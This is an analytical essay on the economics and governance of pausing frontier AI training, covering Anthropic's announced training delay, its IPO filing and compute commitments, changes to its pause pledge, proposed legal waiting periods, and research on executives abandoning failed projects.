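WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The delay shouldn't get credit for the rise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing about a delay of more than a month. Still, the announcement doesn't seem to have frightened many investors.

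The same post complains that only Anthropic knows the original start date, and that outsiders won't see the new one either. The complaint is fair, but a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something.

### The building went on

Construction was still under way at Project Jupiter in October, soon after OpenAI's September pause, and largely continued elsewhere. Anthropic signed up for more computing around the time it was choosing to delay pretraining. The ceiling on its SpaceXAI agreement rose from $84.5 billion in the early prospectus to $120.5 billion in the October filing. By November its long-term purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against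 comparing such totals directly because each includes different obligations, though the two SpaceXAI figures describe the same agreement.

Companies plan computing capacity too far ahead for a short pause to affect construction. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before needing it, so a six-week delay at the end of 2026 mostly affects computers it ordered in 2025. A developer that expected to train more slowly for years might order less, but neither company has said it expects that.

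Later pauses may be harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That would cover the deals for about 15 months. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, but the company is counting on new models to sustain that growth, and a long pause would delay them.

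### Is private restraint cheaper?

Private companies can stop quickly. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. Amodei therefore didn't need to persuade a parliament, a planning court or even the company's other shareholders.

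Competition makes the same companies reluctant to stop for long. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. thezvi interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but wanted the rest of the industry to join any general slowdown. Yet Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed a training run unilaterally, so the policy still leaves room for short pauses.

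Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, which Amodei calls an experiment and may lengthen. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. The legal wait would be at least four times as long, which gives some indication of how much competition matters. A government can reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting by applying one rule to every company in the country, though it can't bind foreign rivals.

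The February change also shows that a promise of restraint may do little to bind a company. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some of those sacrifices may have been large, but they were voluntary, and Anthropic could choose differently next time.

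The record on building supports the claim even less. Local governments made most of the 16 cancellations Relae counted, and companies that withdrew sites usually blamed power, costs or residents. These cases show that companies will abandon a site that looks unprofitable or impossible to build, but they are weak evidence that a company would give up a profitable site because of the AI somebody might train there.

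### Chief executives and their own projects

Executives can be as attached to a project as politicians are. Altman, Ellison and Son all publicly backed Stargate, and they would lose some standing with investors if they dropped it. They may also be reluctant to admit a mistake to themselves, as the business students in Staw's experiment seemed to be.

Michael Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that around the time a company changed its chief executive, it was more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. This happened after ordinary retirements as well as forced departures, so boards dismissing chief executives for bad acquisitions can't be the whole explanation.

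One explanation is that chief executives protect their own decisions and their successors feel no need to. Successors also have a selfish reason to sell early, because they can blame the loss on their predecessor and make their own later results look better. Labour ministers had a similar incentive with the Edinburgh supercomputer. Either way, the study suggests that a change of leader makes it easier to drop a failed project in companies as well as governments.

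Many of the executives behind AI megaprojects are founders, who tend to stay much longer than hired managers. Anthropic's founders can keep control after selling nearly all their shares, and Son has led SoftBank since he founded it in 1981. A founder-led company may be able to stop a project within hours, but it could be decades before a successor with no stake in the original decision takes over. Presidents have to leave on schedule, so Macron will be out of office well before SoftBank's first French sites are due, while Son could still be running SoftBank.
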